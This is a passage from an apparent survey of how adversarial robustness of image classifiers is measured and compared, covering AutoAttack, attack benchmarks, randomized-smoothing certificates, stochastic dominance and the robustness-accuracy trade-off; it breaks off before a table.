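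The paper that introduced DeepFool had reported a similar reversal four years earlier. It compared two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, by the average length of the perturbation needed to fool them, relative to the length of the image. GoogLeNet looked more robust than CaffeNet under the fast gradient sign method (4.7% against 3.5%) but less robust under DeepFool (0.19% against 0.27%). The two methods' figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the fast gradient figures use one ε for the whole dataset, chosen so that the network misclassifies 90% of images. But DeepFool's perturbations were more than ten times smaller, so the fast gradient figures were a poor basis for any ranking.

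### AutoAttack

PGD is much stronger than a one-step attack, but it can also fail badly. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of its failures to its fixed step size and the loss it tries to increase.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. When p is very close to 1, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Large scores alone can cause this. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes no label, and therefore no minimum distance, but it can make PGD fail. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero until they divided the scores by a constant, after which the same attack gave a much lower robust accuracy.

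They proposed a loss that is unaffected by such rescaling:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where z_y is the score of the correct label. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction alike, so the ratio stays the same. They also wrote a version of PGD, called APGD, that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

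AutoAttack consists of APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a version of the DLR loss that targets nine wrong labels in turn, FAB (a minimum-norm attack that follows the boundary) and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Croce and Hein tested it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. They recommended it as a minimum test for new defences but didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack.

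### Scoring an attack against the best known result

AutoAttack's figures don't show how much a better attack could lower them. AttackBench partly addresses this by comparing each attack with the best result from a large pool of attacks. For every image, Cinà and colleagues keep the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found. Scionis and colleagues call the resulting curve the attack frontier.

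Let ρₐ(ε) be the robust accuracy that attack a measures at size ε, and let ε₀ be the smallest size at which the frontier reaches zero. The area under the attack's curve is

AUSECₐ = ∫ ρₐ(ε) dε, from 0 to ε₀.

A stronger attack has a smaller area. The attack's local optimality compares this area with that of the frontier, written a*:

ξₐ = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − AUSECₐ) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − AUSECₐ*).

Here ρ(0) is clean accuracy, so ρ(0) · ε₀ is the area under the curve if an attack fails at every size up to ε₀. The index equals 1 for an attack that matches the frontier and 0 for one that never succeeds in this range. Global optimality is the average of ξₐ over several models.

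The five inputs used earlier to illustrate minimum distance can serve as an example, with a second invented attack added.

| Input | True minimum distance | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The frontier reaches zero at 0.32, so ε₀ = 0.32. The area under each curve up to that point is the average of the distances, with any distance above 0.32 counted as 0.32. The areas are 0.106 for A, 0.118 for B and 0.102 for the frontier. With a clean accuracy of 0.8, the full rectangle has an area of 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.256. Subtracting each curve's area from this leaves 0.150 for A, 0.138 for B and 0.154 for the frontier. A's optimality is 0.150/0.154, or 97%, and B's is 0.138/0.154, or 90%.

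The index has two weaknesses. First, the frontier is only the best of the attacks tried. The area under the true curve is 0.096, smaller than the frontier's 0.102, so an attack could score 100% and still overestimate the true area. Second, ε₀ depends on the single most robust input. If both attacks needed a perturbation of size 3.2 for the fifth input, and nothing else changed, their scores would rise to 99.8% and 99.1%. Scores in the high nineties may therefore hide real differences.

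Larger differences in optimality are informative. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, FMN had a global optimality of 90.8%, compared with 40.6% for the better DeepFool implementation. None of the 102 attack implementations reached 100%, which suggests that combining attacks is worthwhile.

Implementations of the same attack also differed in score. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version made five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its queries before trying smaller sizes. But under ℓ2 on ImageNet, the original code scored 36.2%, while a version in another library that used the DLR loss by default scored 95.9%. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, therefore warn researchers to check library code before trusting a robustness figure that depends on it.

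### Dividing a query budget among attacks

Running a hundred attacks on every new model would be impractical. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automated the choice of a few complementary attacks, but only for a single ε. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues automated the choice for whole curves. They started from seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and a new minimum-norm version of APGD, and added random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. They then had to decide how to divide a fixed number of queries among these runs.

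The method assigns queries greedily, starting from none. At each step, it compares the possible increases to a single run's query allowance, which is set in hundreds up to 1,000. It makes the increase with the largest gain in average optimality per added query, and repeats this until the budget is spent or no increase helps.

Suppose 100 queries on one attack would raise average optimality by 60 points, and 400 would raise it by 90. The first option gains more per query (0.6 points rather than 0.225), so the method assigns 100 queries to that attack. Another 300 queries on it would add 30 points, or 0.1 per query. If 100 queries on a second attack would add 15 points, or 0.15 per query, the method assigns the next 100 queries to the second attack. With a budget of 4,000 queries for ℓ∞, the method assigned 800 to FMN and the rest to the new version of APGD with two different losses, including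 1,800 for random restarts.

Scionis and colleagues chose these divisions using 17 of their 30 models and tested them on the other 13. The table gives the number of those 13 models on which the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack. The first two columns compare optimality over the whole curve, and the last two compare robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual perturbation size.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | One size, 4,000 queries | One size, 12,000 queries |
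|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

The ℓ2 result is the strongest. With 4,000 queries, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on 12 of 13 models, and on the other model AutoAttack's optimality was already 99.99%. For the ImageNet model by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, robust accuracy at an ℓ2 size of 3.0 was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-query ensemble. The number of queries AutoAttack uses also varies, because it stops attacking an image once the model misclassifies it. At the usual ℓ2 sizes, it used between 372 and 7,006 queries per image on these 13 models to estimate only one point on each curve.

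Under ℓ∞, the setting of most published results, there is little reason to replace AutoAttack at a single perturbation size. The 12,000-query ensemble was weaker on eight of the 13 models, but only by 0.2 percentage points on average across all 13.

The whole-curve comparison also somewhat favours the ensembles. AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues used straight lines to connect its results at the ten perturbation sizes they tested. Where the real curve falls below these lines, they overstate the area under it and make AutoAttack look weaker. Every attack in the ensembles' pool uses gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles can't properly test defences that hide or distort gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for such cases. The 12,000-query ensembles scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the same 13 models under ℓ0, for which AutoAttack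 has no version.

### Certificates from random noise

Giving an attack more queries can only lower its estimated robustness curve, and never shows that the estimate has reached the true curve. Randomised smoothing provides certificates, which bound the true curve from below, for networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight ℓ2 guarantee for the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

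Smoothing turns a base classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an image x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, many times over, and returns the label that f gives most often. Let p_A be the probability that f returns this label on a noisy copy, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label to every input within an ℓ2 distance of less than

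R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If p_B is taken to be as large as it could be, 1 − p_A, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, for example, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With p_A = 0.99 it is 1.16.

The proof considers the worst base classifier f that fits the observed probability. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the worst f has a straight boundary at right angles to that shift, because the shift then carries as many copies as possible across the boundary. For this f, the probability of the original label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example with p_A = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers it from 90% to 61%, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone. A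 particular network may be more robust than this worst case, so R is a lower bound on the minimum distance of a correctly labelled image.

In practice, p_A has to be estimated from samples, which limits the radius that can be certified. Suppose all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. The chance of this would be less than one in a thousand if p_A were below 0.9931, so p_A is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is 2.46σ. If all of 100,000 copies got the same label, the radius would rise only to 3.81σ. A certified curve computed with that many copies must be zero beyond 3.81σ, however robust the classifier is.

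The noise level σ determines the perturbation sizes at which the certified curve is high. Cohen and colleagues reported the best of their noise levels at each of four perturbation sizes on ImageNet. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel value by the full range from 0 to 255, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each.

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at the sizes where this σ was best |
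|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at size 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at size 1.0, 19% at size 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at size 3.0 |

The classifier that certified 12% of images at size 3.0 had clean accuracy 23 points below that of the least noisy classifier. The formula helps explain this trade-off. An easy image with p_A = 0.99 at σ = 0.25 has a radius of 0.58, and if p_A drops to 0.80 at σ = 1.0, the radius still grows to 0.84. But an image that f labels correctly on only 70% of noisy copies at σ = 0.25 may lose its majority at σ = 1.0, and then g misclassifies it even without an adversary. More noise therefore increases the radius of easy images but makes g misclassify some hard ones. Choosing σ means choosing which perturbation sizes matter most. Anyone who uses a single summary, such as the average certified radius, makes the same choice less visibly.

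Cohen and colleagues credit Lecuyer and colleagues with training the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier, also by smoothing but with a looser guarantee. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that combined smoothing with adversarial training to get larger radii, work that chose σ to maximise the radius, and several results on the method's limits. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, so smoothing can't certify a published network as it stands. Other certificates apply to the network itself, but De Palma found in 2026 that verifiers still can't handle adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time. Many of the models that do best under attack therefore have no useful certified curve.

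### Comparing two models from their bounds

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new model with an established one. They attack the established model with 12,000 queries per image and the new one with only 4,000. If the new model's curve is already lower at every perturbation size, they reject the new model, because more queries could only lower its curve further. The new model could still be more robust, since the established model's curve is also only an upper bound, and a better attack might bring it below the new model's.

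Proving that model A is more robust than model B at a given perturbation size ε requires a lower bound on A's robust accuracy and an upper bound on B's. If A's certified accuracy at ε is higher than B's accuracy under attack at the same ε, then A is more robust at that size. Both figures must use the same norm and test images, and A's certificate must apply to the classifier being compared, which for randomized smoothing is the smoothed classifier g.

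Often B's attack curve lies between A's two curves instead. Suppose that at some ε, A has 60% accuracy under attack and 20% certified accuracy, while B has 45% under attack and 10% certified. If B's true robust accuracy is 40%, A's could be 55% or 25%, so either model could be more robust. A can be ahead by at most 50 points (60 − 10) and B by at most 25 (45 − 20). To prove that A is more robust, researchers would have to raise A's certified accuracy or lower B's accuracy under attack until A's certified accuracy was the higher of the two. To prove that B is more robust, they would need both a stronger attack on A and better certificates for B, because B's certified accuracy can't exceed 45%, which is below A's 60% accuracy under attack.

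Most published rankings use attack curves alone. A's 15-point lead under attack is still evidence in its favour, but how strong that evidence is depends on the attack. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, the 12,000-query ensemble never lowered AutoAttack's figure at the usual perturbation size by more than 4.8 points, so a model with a 15-point lead under AutoAttack would probably still lead under a stronger attack of the same kind. ADP led Convex by 19 points under the fast gradient sign method but lost that lead under 20 steps of BIM.

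## When one classifier is more robust at every size

One classifier dominates another if its robustness curve is at least as high at every perturbation size, and higher at some. Researchers can then rank the two without choosing a size or deciding how much each size matters. Dominance is only a partial order, because it doesn't rank classifiers whose curves cross.

### Dominance among five training methods

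The five CIFAR-10 networks that Risse and colleagues tested show how far dominance can go. Their robust accuracies at 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255 give these results:

| Training method | Dominates | Unranked against |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | Universal margin, ordinary | Adversarial, margin + adversarial |
| Margin + adversarial | Universal margin, ordinary | Adversarial, certified |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | Certified, margin + adversarial, universal margin |
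| Universal margin | Ordinary | Adversarial |
| Ordinary | None | None |

In six of the ten pairs, one method dominates the other, meaning it is more robust at all three sizes. Ordinary training and universal margin regularisation can be ruled out because at least one other method dominates each of them. None of the remaining three methods dominates another, so we can't choose among them this way.

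Two classifiers can be unranked without being tied. Adversarial training is unranked against both universal margin regularisation and certified training, yet certified training beats universal margin regularisation by at least 11 points at every measured size. If unranked classifiers were tied, those two would also be tied with each other.

Two of the four pairs are unranked because of a single percentage point, or about 100 of the 10,000 test images. Certified training would dominate margin regularisation plus adversarial training if it did not trail by one point at 1/255, and adversarial training would dominate universal margin regularisation if it did not trail by one point at 8/255. Dominance does not depend on the size of a lead, so a one-point deficit at one perturbation size prevents a ranking just as a 19-point deficit would.

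The table also leaves out size zero, where ordinary training usually does best. Ordinary training comes last only because the table starts at 1/255. Bunzel compared 184 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100. Only two of the 184 had higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. So the other 182 can't dominate their counterparts over a range that includes zero, however much better they do under attack.

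### Why dominance agrees with every weighting of sizes

If D is the minimum distance of a randomly drawn input and F is the cumulative distribution function of D, robust accuracy is ρ(ε) = 1 − F(ε). Classifier A therefore dominates classifier B when F for A is never above F for B and is below it somewhere. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance and use it to compare gambles when they know only that people prefer more to less. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) explains that the dominant option has the higher expected utility for every non-decreasing utility function.

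To apply this to classifiers, let u(D) be the value that someone places on a minimum distance of D. If u is smooth and never decreases, the average value is

E[u(D)] = u(0) + ∫ u′(ε) ρ(ε) dε, from 0 to infinity.

The slope u′(ε) is a nonnegative weight on robust accuracy at size ε. If A's curve is at least as high as B's everywhere, A's weighted average is at least as high whatever the weights are. If B's curve is higher over even a short range of sizes, someone could put all the weight there and prefer B. So two people who weight the sizes differently can disagree about which of two classifiers is more robust only if the curves cross.

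Dominance compares whole distributions, so it doesn't guarantee better robustness on any particular input. Suppose A's minimum distances on three images are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02, and B's on the same images are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09. In ascending order, A's distances are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, each larger than B's distance at the same rank, so A dominates B. But B is far more robust on the third image, and a user who cares most about images of that kind might reasonably choose B.

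### Second-order dominance

A weaker test, second-order stochastic dominance, can rank some classifiers whose curves cross. A passes the test against B if

∫ ρ_A(ε) dε ≥ ∫ ρ_B(ε) dε, both from 0 to t, for every t,

and A's area is larger for some t. As with AttackBench's areas, the area up to t is the average minimum distance, with larger distances counted as t. Passing the test means that A does at least as well as B under every set of weights that never increases with ε. Such weights favour fragile inputs: raising a minimum distance from 0.01 to 0.02 counts at least as much as raising one from 0.10 to 0.11.

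For example, suppose A has a minimum distance of 0.04 on every image, while B has 0.02 on half the images and 0.05 on the other half.

| Size t | A's robust accuracy | B's robust accuracy | A's area up to t | B's area up to t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 50% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 50% | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 0.04 | 0% | 50% | 0.040 | 0.030 |
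| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0.040 | 0.035 |

The curves cross at 0.04, so neither classifier dominates in the first-order sense. But A's area is never smaller than B's, so A dominates in the second-order sense. If the half of the images on which B is most robust had a minimum distance of 0.07, B's area would exceed A's for t above 0.06, and neither classifier would dominate in either sense.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) used tests of second-order dominance to choose between language models, because first-order dominance doesn't capture how a model performs in its worst cases. It considered those cases important for robustness, among other properties. *Beyond Expectations* described applications of stochastic dominance in machine learning as scarce.

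A classifier with lower clean accuracy can never pass the second-order test against one with higher clean accuracy, because its area is smaller when t is close to zero. This is a serious limitation for robust classifiers, since a robust network can't outrank an ordinary one that is even slightly more accurate on clean images. In the example that Göpfert and colleagues redrew, neither classifier passes against the other. The single-feature classifier fails because it is less accurate on clean inputs, and the averaging classifier fails because its average minimum distance is 0.3, compared with 0.9 for the single-feature classifier.

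The test probably can't separate adversarial from certified training in the CIFAR-10 table either. Adversarial training leads at 1/255 and probably at smaller sizes too, so certified training is unlikely to pass. But certified training leads by about 15 points on average between 4/255 and 8/255, if straight lines join the measured values. Adversarial training can lead by at most 43 points below 1/255, because certified training's accuracy is still 57% at 1/255. The range below 1/255 is a quarter as wide as the range from 4/255 to 8/255, so even the largest possible lead there would not make up for the area adversarial training loses at the larger sizes.

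### Two Gaussian classes

These rankings would be easy if one classifier were the best possible at every perturbation size. Whether one exists depends on the data. In a simple example, each input is a single number x, and a share p of inputs is positive. Both classes are normally distributed with variance 1, and the mean is 2 for the positive class and −2 for the negative class. A classifier with boundary c labels x positive if x is greater than c.

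An adversary who can move x by ε makes a positive input fail if x is at most c + ε, and a negative one if x is at least c − ε. The robust error is therefore

p · Φ(c + ε − 2) + (1 − p) · Φ(ε − 2 − c).

This is also the clean error for two classes with means 2 − ε and −(2 − ε), so the adversary in effect pulls the classes together. For ε below 2, the boundary with the lowest error is

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / (2(2 − ε)).

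With equal classes, p is 0.5, the logarithm is zero and the best boundary stays at 0. Its error is 2.3% at size 0, 6.7% at size 0.5 and 15.9% at size 1, and no other classifier has a lower error at any size below 2. Above 2, a classifier that always outputs the same label has a lower error, exactly 50%.

With p = 0.9, the best boundary moves from −0.55 at size 0 to −0.73 at size 0.5 and −1.10 at size 1.

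| Boundary | Error at size 0 | Error at size 0.5 | Error at size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.55 | **1.22%** | 3.53% | 8.72% |
| −0.73 | 1.31% | **3.37%** | 7.69% |
| −1.10 | 1.92% | 3.86% | **7.01%** |

Each boundary is best at one of the three sizes, so none is best at all three. The curves for −0.55 and −1.10 cross near size 0.63. Second-order dominance doesn't rank these two either, because −0.55 has the lower error on clean inputs but −1.10 has the larger average minimum distance (2.89 versus 2.44).

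Moving the boundary reduces errors on the common, positive class but increases them on the rare, negative class. At size 1, moving it from −0.55 to −1.10 cuts the error on positive inputs from 6.1% to 1.8% but raises the error on negative inputs from 33% to 54%. Even without an adversary, the error on negative inputs rises from 7% to 18%. This increase is easy to miss in overall robust accuracy because nine in ten inputs are positive.

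Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved that these boundaries are optimal among all classifiers, including deep networks. Their theorem covers inputs with any number of features, as long as the adversary is limited in ℓ2. The proof uses the fact that, under a normal distribution, a half-space gains the least probability of all regions with the same starting probability when each expands by ε in every direction. Replacing a complicated error region with a half-space of the same probability therefore never helps the adversary. When p is 0.9, no training method or amount of data can produce a classifier that is best at both size 0 and size 1.

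With three classes, the optimal classifier can change abruptly. Dobriban and colleagues consider three normally distributed classes in a row, containing 35%, 30% and 35% of the inputs. The best classifier for clean inputs uses all three labels, but one that never outputs the middle label can have a lower robust error. A small change in the perturbation size or the class shares can make dropping the middle class optimal.

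### Arguments that the trade-off is inherent

Robust networks usually lose clean accuracy, and researchers disagree about why. Unequal class sizes can't be the reason on CIFAR-10, because its ten classes are the same size. If the data make the loss unavoidable, no classifier can be best at every perturbation size. If the cause is too little data or poor training methods, such a classifier might exist, though nobody has trained one.

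Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known argument for an inherent trade-off in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They used the distribution behind the averaging and single-feature classifiers, where p is the accuracy of the strong first feature and η is the lean of each weak one. They proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ on this distribution has a robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p) against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 2η or more. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

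In the proof, the adversary makes inputs from one class look like inputs from the other. With perturbations of size 2η, it can make every weak feature lean toward the other class. A positive input whose first feature is correct then looks exactly like a clean negative input whose first feature is wrong. A classifier with very high clean accuracy has to label most such inputs negative, so the attack succeeds. More data wouldn't help, because the two kinds of input are indistinguishable.

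Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on different amounts of real data. Adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it with the full datasets. This counts against the simplest version of the data explanation, in which the loss of clean accuracy shrinks steadily as data are added. It doesn't show what would happen with far more data than these datasets contain.

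*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, gives a starker example. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean errors, but an adversary that can move inputs by ε can always push an input into a neighbouring stripe, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an adversary, so neither classifier dominates the other. However, the adversary in this example also changes the correct label, so the example is weak evidence about perturbations that leave the correct label unchanged.

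A broader limit applies to every image classifier, including people. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, considered all possible images of a given size and any class that contains at most half of them. For 32-by-32 colour images with 8 bits per channel, their bound implies that an ℓ2 perturbation of about 2.1, about four times the size RobustBench uses, can change the label of more than half the images in such a class. However, nearly all possible images look like static, so the bound reveals little about photographs. The bound also limits how high any robustness curve can be, but one classifier could still have the highest curve at every size.

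### Arguments that data and training are to blame

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied directly to Tsipras and colleagues. They found that differently labelled images in four standard datasets were more than twice the usual ε apart, except for a few duplicated or noisy images. They proved that when classes are separated like this, some classifier stays perfectly accurate under perturbations of up to half the separation, so no other classifier can do better at any size in that range.

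Yang and colleagues' proof builds the classifier from the full extent of each class, which can't be fully known from a training set. They therefore looked at how well real networks generalise. Adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training all did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and robust self-training and improved both clean and robust test accuracy. This is good evidence that training methods cause part of the loss in accuracy, though dropout didn't eliminate that loss.

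Robust classifiers may need more training examples than classifiers that are only accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple distribution in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), and their result holds for any training algorithm or type of model. In their example, one training input is enough for an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly as the square root of the number of features.

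Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found a much larger gap. In their construction, all features but the last are randomly +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last feature is a tiny number whose sign gives the label. A learner can get perfect clean accuracy by using that sign, but a small perturbation can set the feature to zero. The other features also determine the label, so a perfectly robust classifier exists, but learning it requires seeing nearly every combination of those features.

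For 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the construction uses 23 features. The 22 large ones have about 4.2 million combinations, and each added feature doubles that number. The training examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations. The learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over the possible labelling functions, is at most 50.6%, barely better than chance.

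Prach and Lampert's example and the one by Tsipras and colleagues both contain weak features that predict the label well but that an adversary can erase or reverse. The strong feature that remains in the Tsipras example is wrong 5% of the time when p is 0.95, and more data cannot correct this, whereas the strong features in Prach and Lampert's example determine the label completely, and a classifier could learn how with enough data. The disagreement about real images is largely about which example they resemble.

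CIFAR-10 contains weak but useful features. Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 components, ordered from most to least variation across the images. Removing the first 512 left only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. A network trained on just the last 1,024 components, which held 0.02% of the variation, still reached 39%, compared with 10% for guessing. An adversary can easily overwrite such small signals, which helps explain why a robust network can't match an ordinary one trained on the same images.

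Prach and Lampert's other experiments suggest that more data would help a robust network use the larger features. Doubling the number of CIFAR-10 training images raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 size of 36/255 by about five points. One of their networks fitted the training set almost perfectly even under perturbations of size 1 but did much worse on test images, so network capacity was not the limiting factor. The same architecture reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss function. At five points per doubling, raising certified accuracy from 61.7% to 90% would take about 50 times as much data, and they expect the gains to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

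Extra data don't always need human labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) studied robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels additional images and the robust network then learns from them. But *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that robustness grew only logarithmically with the amount of data, and that careful selection mattered more than volume.

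Some additional training data can reduce robustness. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analysed a simple model in which the useful signal in hard inputs is smaller than ε. Adding hard training examples improved clean accuracy on hard test inputs but reduced robust accuracy on them, because the adversary could reverse the signal the classifier had learned to use.

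### How large an unavoidable trade-off would be

Even where a trade-off is unavoidable, it may be tiny at small perturbation sizes ε. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied two-class problems with no restriction on the shape of the boundary. They proved that, under mild conditions on the data, the best robust boundary lies within a constant times ε of the best clean boundary if the latter is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners.

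The Gaussian example with p = 0.9 fits this result. For an ε of 0.1, the best boundary moves by only 0.03, and clean error rises by about 0.002 percentage points. The increase is small because a boundary at −0.55 minimizes clean error, and small moves near a minimum change the error very little.

Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on simple classifiers, including a paper in which Nakkiran attributed the trade-off to simplicity. They describe the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, although it covers every classifier. The two results are still compatible, because Tsipras and colleagues consider perturbations large enough to reverse the weak features, whereas Morris and colleagues consider what happens as ε shrinks for fixed data.

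The new theorem gives little practical reassurance about images. Its constant can grow with the number of features, d, and the version for finite data may need on the order of (1/ε)^(3d) examples. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 features. So a classifier with almost no trade-off could exist but be impossible to learn from any realistic dataset.

For CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation sizes, the evidence points more to limits in data and training methods than to an unavoidable conflict. People label most of these images correctly and aren't fooled by changes of 8/255, and robust test accuracy still rises with more training data. But nobody can yet train a classifier that avoids the conflict, so the possibility of one doesn't help to rank existing classifiers.

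## Summarising a curve in one number

Dominance can't rank two classifiers whose curves cross. A single number computed from each curve, usually the area under it, can rank any pair. But the ranking can depend on how we weight the perturbation sizes and on the largest size we include.

### The area equals the mean minimum distance

As before, let D be the minimum distance of a randomly drawn input and ρ(ε) the robust accuracy at size ε. An input survives every size below D and none above it, so D is the length of the range it survives:

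D = ∫ 1[D > ε] dε, from 0 to infinity.

Averaging both sides over all inputs gives

E[D] = ∫ P(D > ε) dε = ∫ ρ(ε) dε.

The five invented inputs used earlier, with distances of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.30, have a mean distance of 0.096. Their curve is at 80% over a width of 0.02, then 60% over 0.02, 40% over 0.08 and 20% over 0.18, so the area under it is also 0.096. The most robust input alone contributes 0.060 of that, nearly two thirds.

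If perturbation sizes have unequal weights, the weighted area under the curve is the mean of W(d), as in the formula for dominance. Here d is the minimum distance, and W(d) is the total weight on sizes from 0 to d.

| Weight on each size | What the summary measures |
|---|---|
| All on one size ε₀ | Robust accuracy at ε₀ |
| Equal at every size | Mean minimum distance |
| Equal up to a limit T, zero beyond | Mean minimum distance, with anything above T counted as T |
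| 1/ε above a small size s, zero below | Mean of log(D/s), with distances below s counted as s |

Equal weights treat each unit of ε as equally valuable, and other weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose classifier A has a minimum distance of 0.04 on every image, while B has 0.01 on half of them and 0.09 on the other half. Equal weights rank B higher, because its mean distance is 0.05 against 0.04 for A. Weights of 1/ε treat each doubling of the distance as equally valuable, so they rank by the geometric mean and put A first, with 0.04 against 0.03.

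The upper limit matters just as much. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the averaging classifier is more accurate at small sizes and the single-feature classifier at larger ones. The averaging classifier has the larger area under its curve up to a limit of 0.2 (0.192 against 0.180), but the single-feature classifier has the larger area up to 0.3 (0.270 against 0.260). The order changes at a limit of about 0.27, well beyond the point near 0.17 where the curves cross.

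For the five CIFAR-10 networks that Risse and colleagues tested, the plain mean of robust accuracy at 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255 gives a complete ranking:

| Training method | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Certified | 42.3% |
| Margin + adversarial | 37.0% |
| Adversarial | 34.0% |
| Universal margin | 27.0% |
| Ordinary | 13.7% |

Other weights can put adversarial training first, but only if they heavily favour the smallest size. If 4/255 and 8/255 share the remaining weight equally, 1/255 needs more than three quarters of the total. No set of weights on these three sizes puts margin regularisation plus adversarial training first, even though no other method dominates it. It beats certified training only at 1/255, and any weighting that favours 1/255 enough to put it ahead of certified training also puts adversarial training ahead of it.

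### Accuracy-robustness area

Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, wanted to compare whole curves without choosing an ε. They proposed the accuracy-robustness area (ARA), which is the area between a classifier's curve and the accuracy N of a naive classifier:

ARA = ∫ max(ρ(ε) − N, 0) dε.

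On CIFAR-10, N is 10%, because a classifier that always answers "cat" is right about one image in ten. It is right about those images however much an adversary changes them, so the plain area under its curve is infinite, but its ARA is zero.

Subtracting the baseline also changes which inputs affect the score. The integral stops at the perturbation size S where robust accuracy falls to N. For CIFAR-10, where N is 10%, the ARA equals the sum of the minimum distances of the least robust 90% of images, divided by the total number of images. Making the most robust 10% even more robust therefore does not increase the ARA.

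Woods and colleagues measure size by root-mean-squared error (RMSE), which is the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values in the image. The change from an all-black to an all-white image then has size 1 at any resolution. To estimate the area, they attack random test images until they have distances for 1,000 that the network labels correctly, and add a zero for every image it mislabels along the way. They applied the measure to these two networks, among others:

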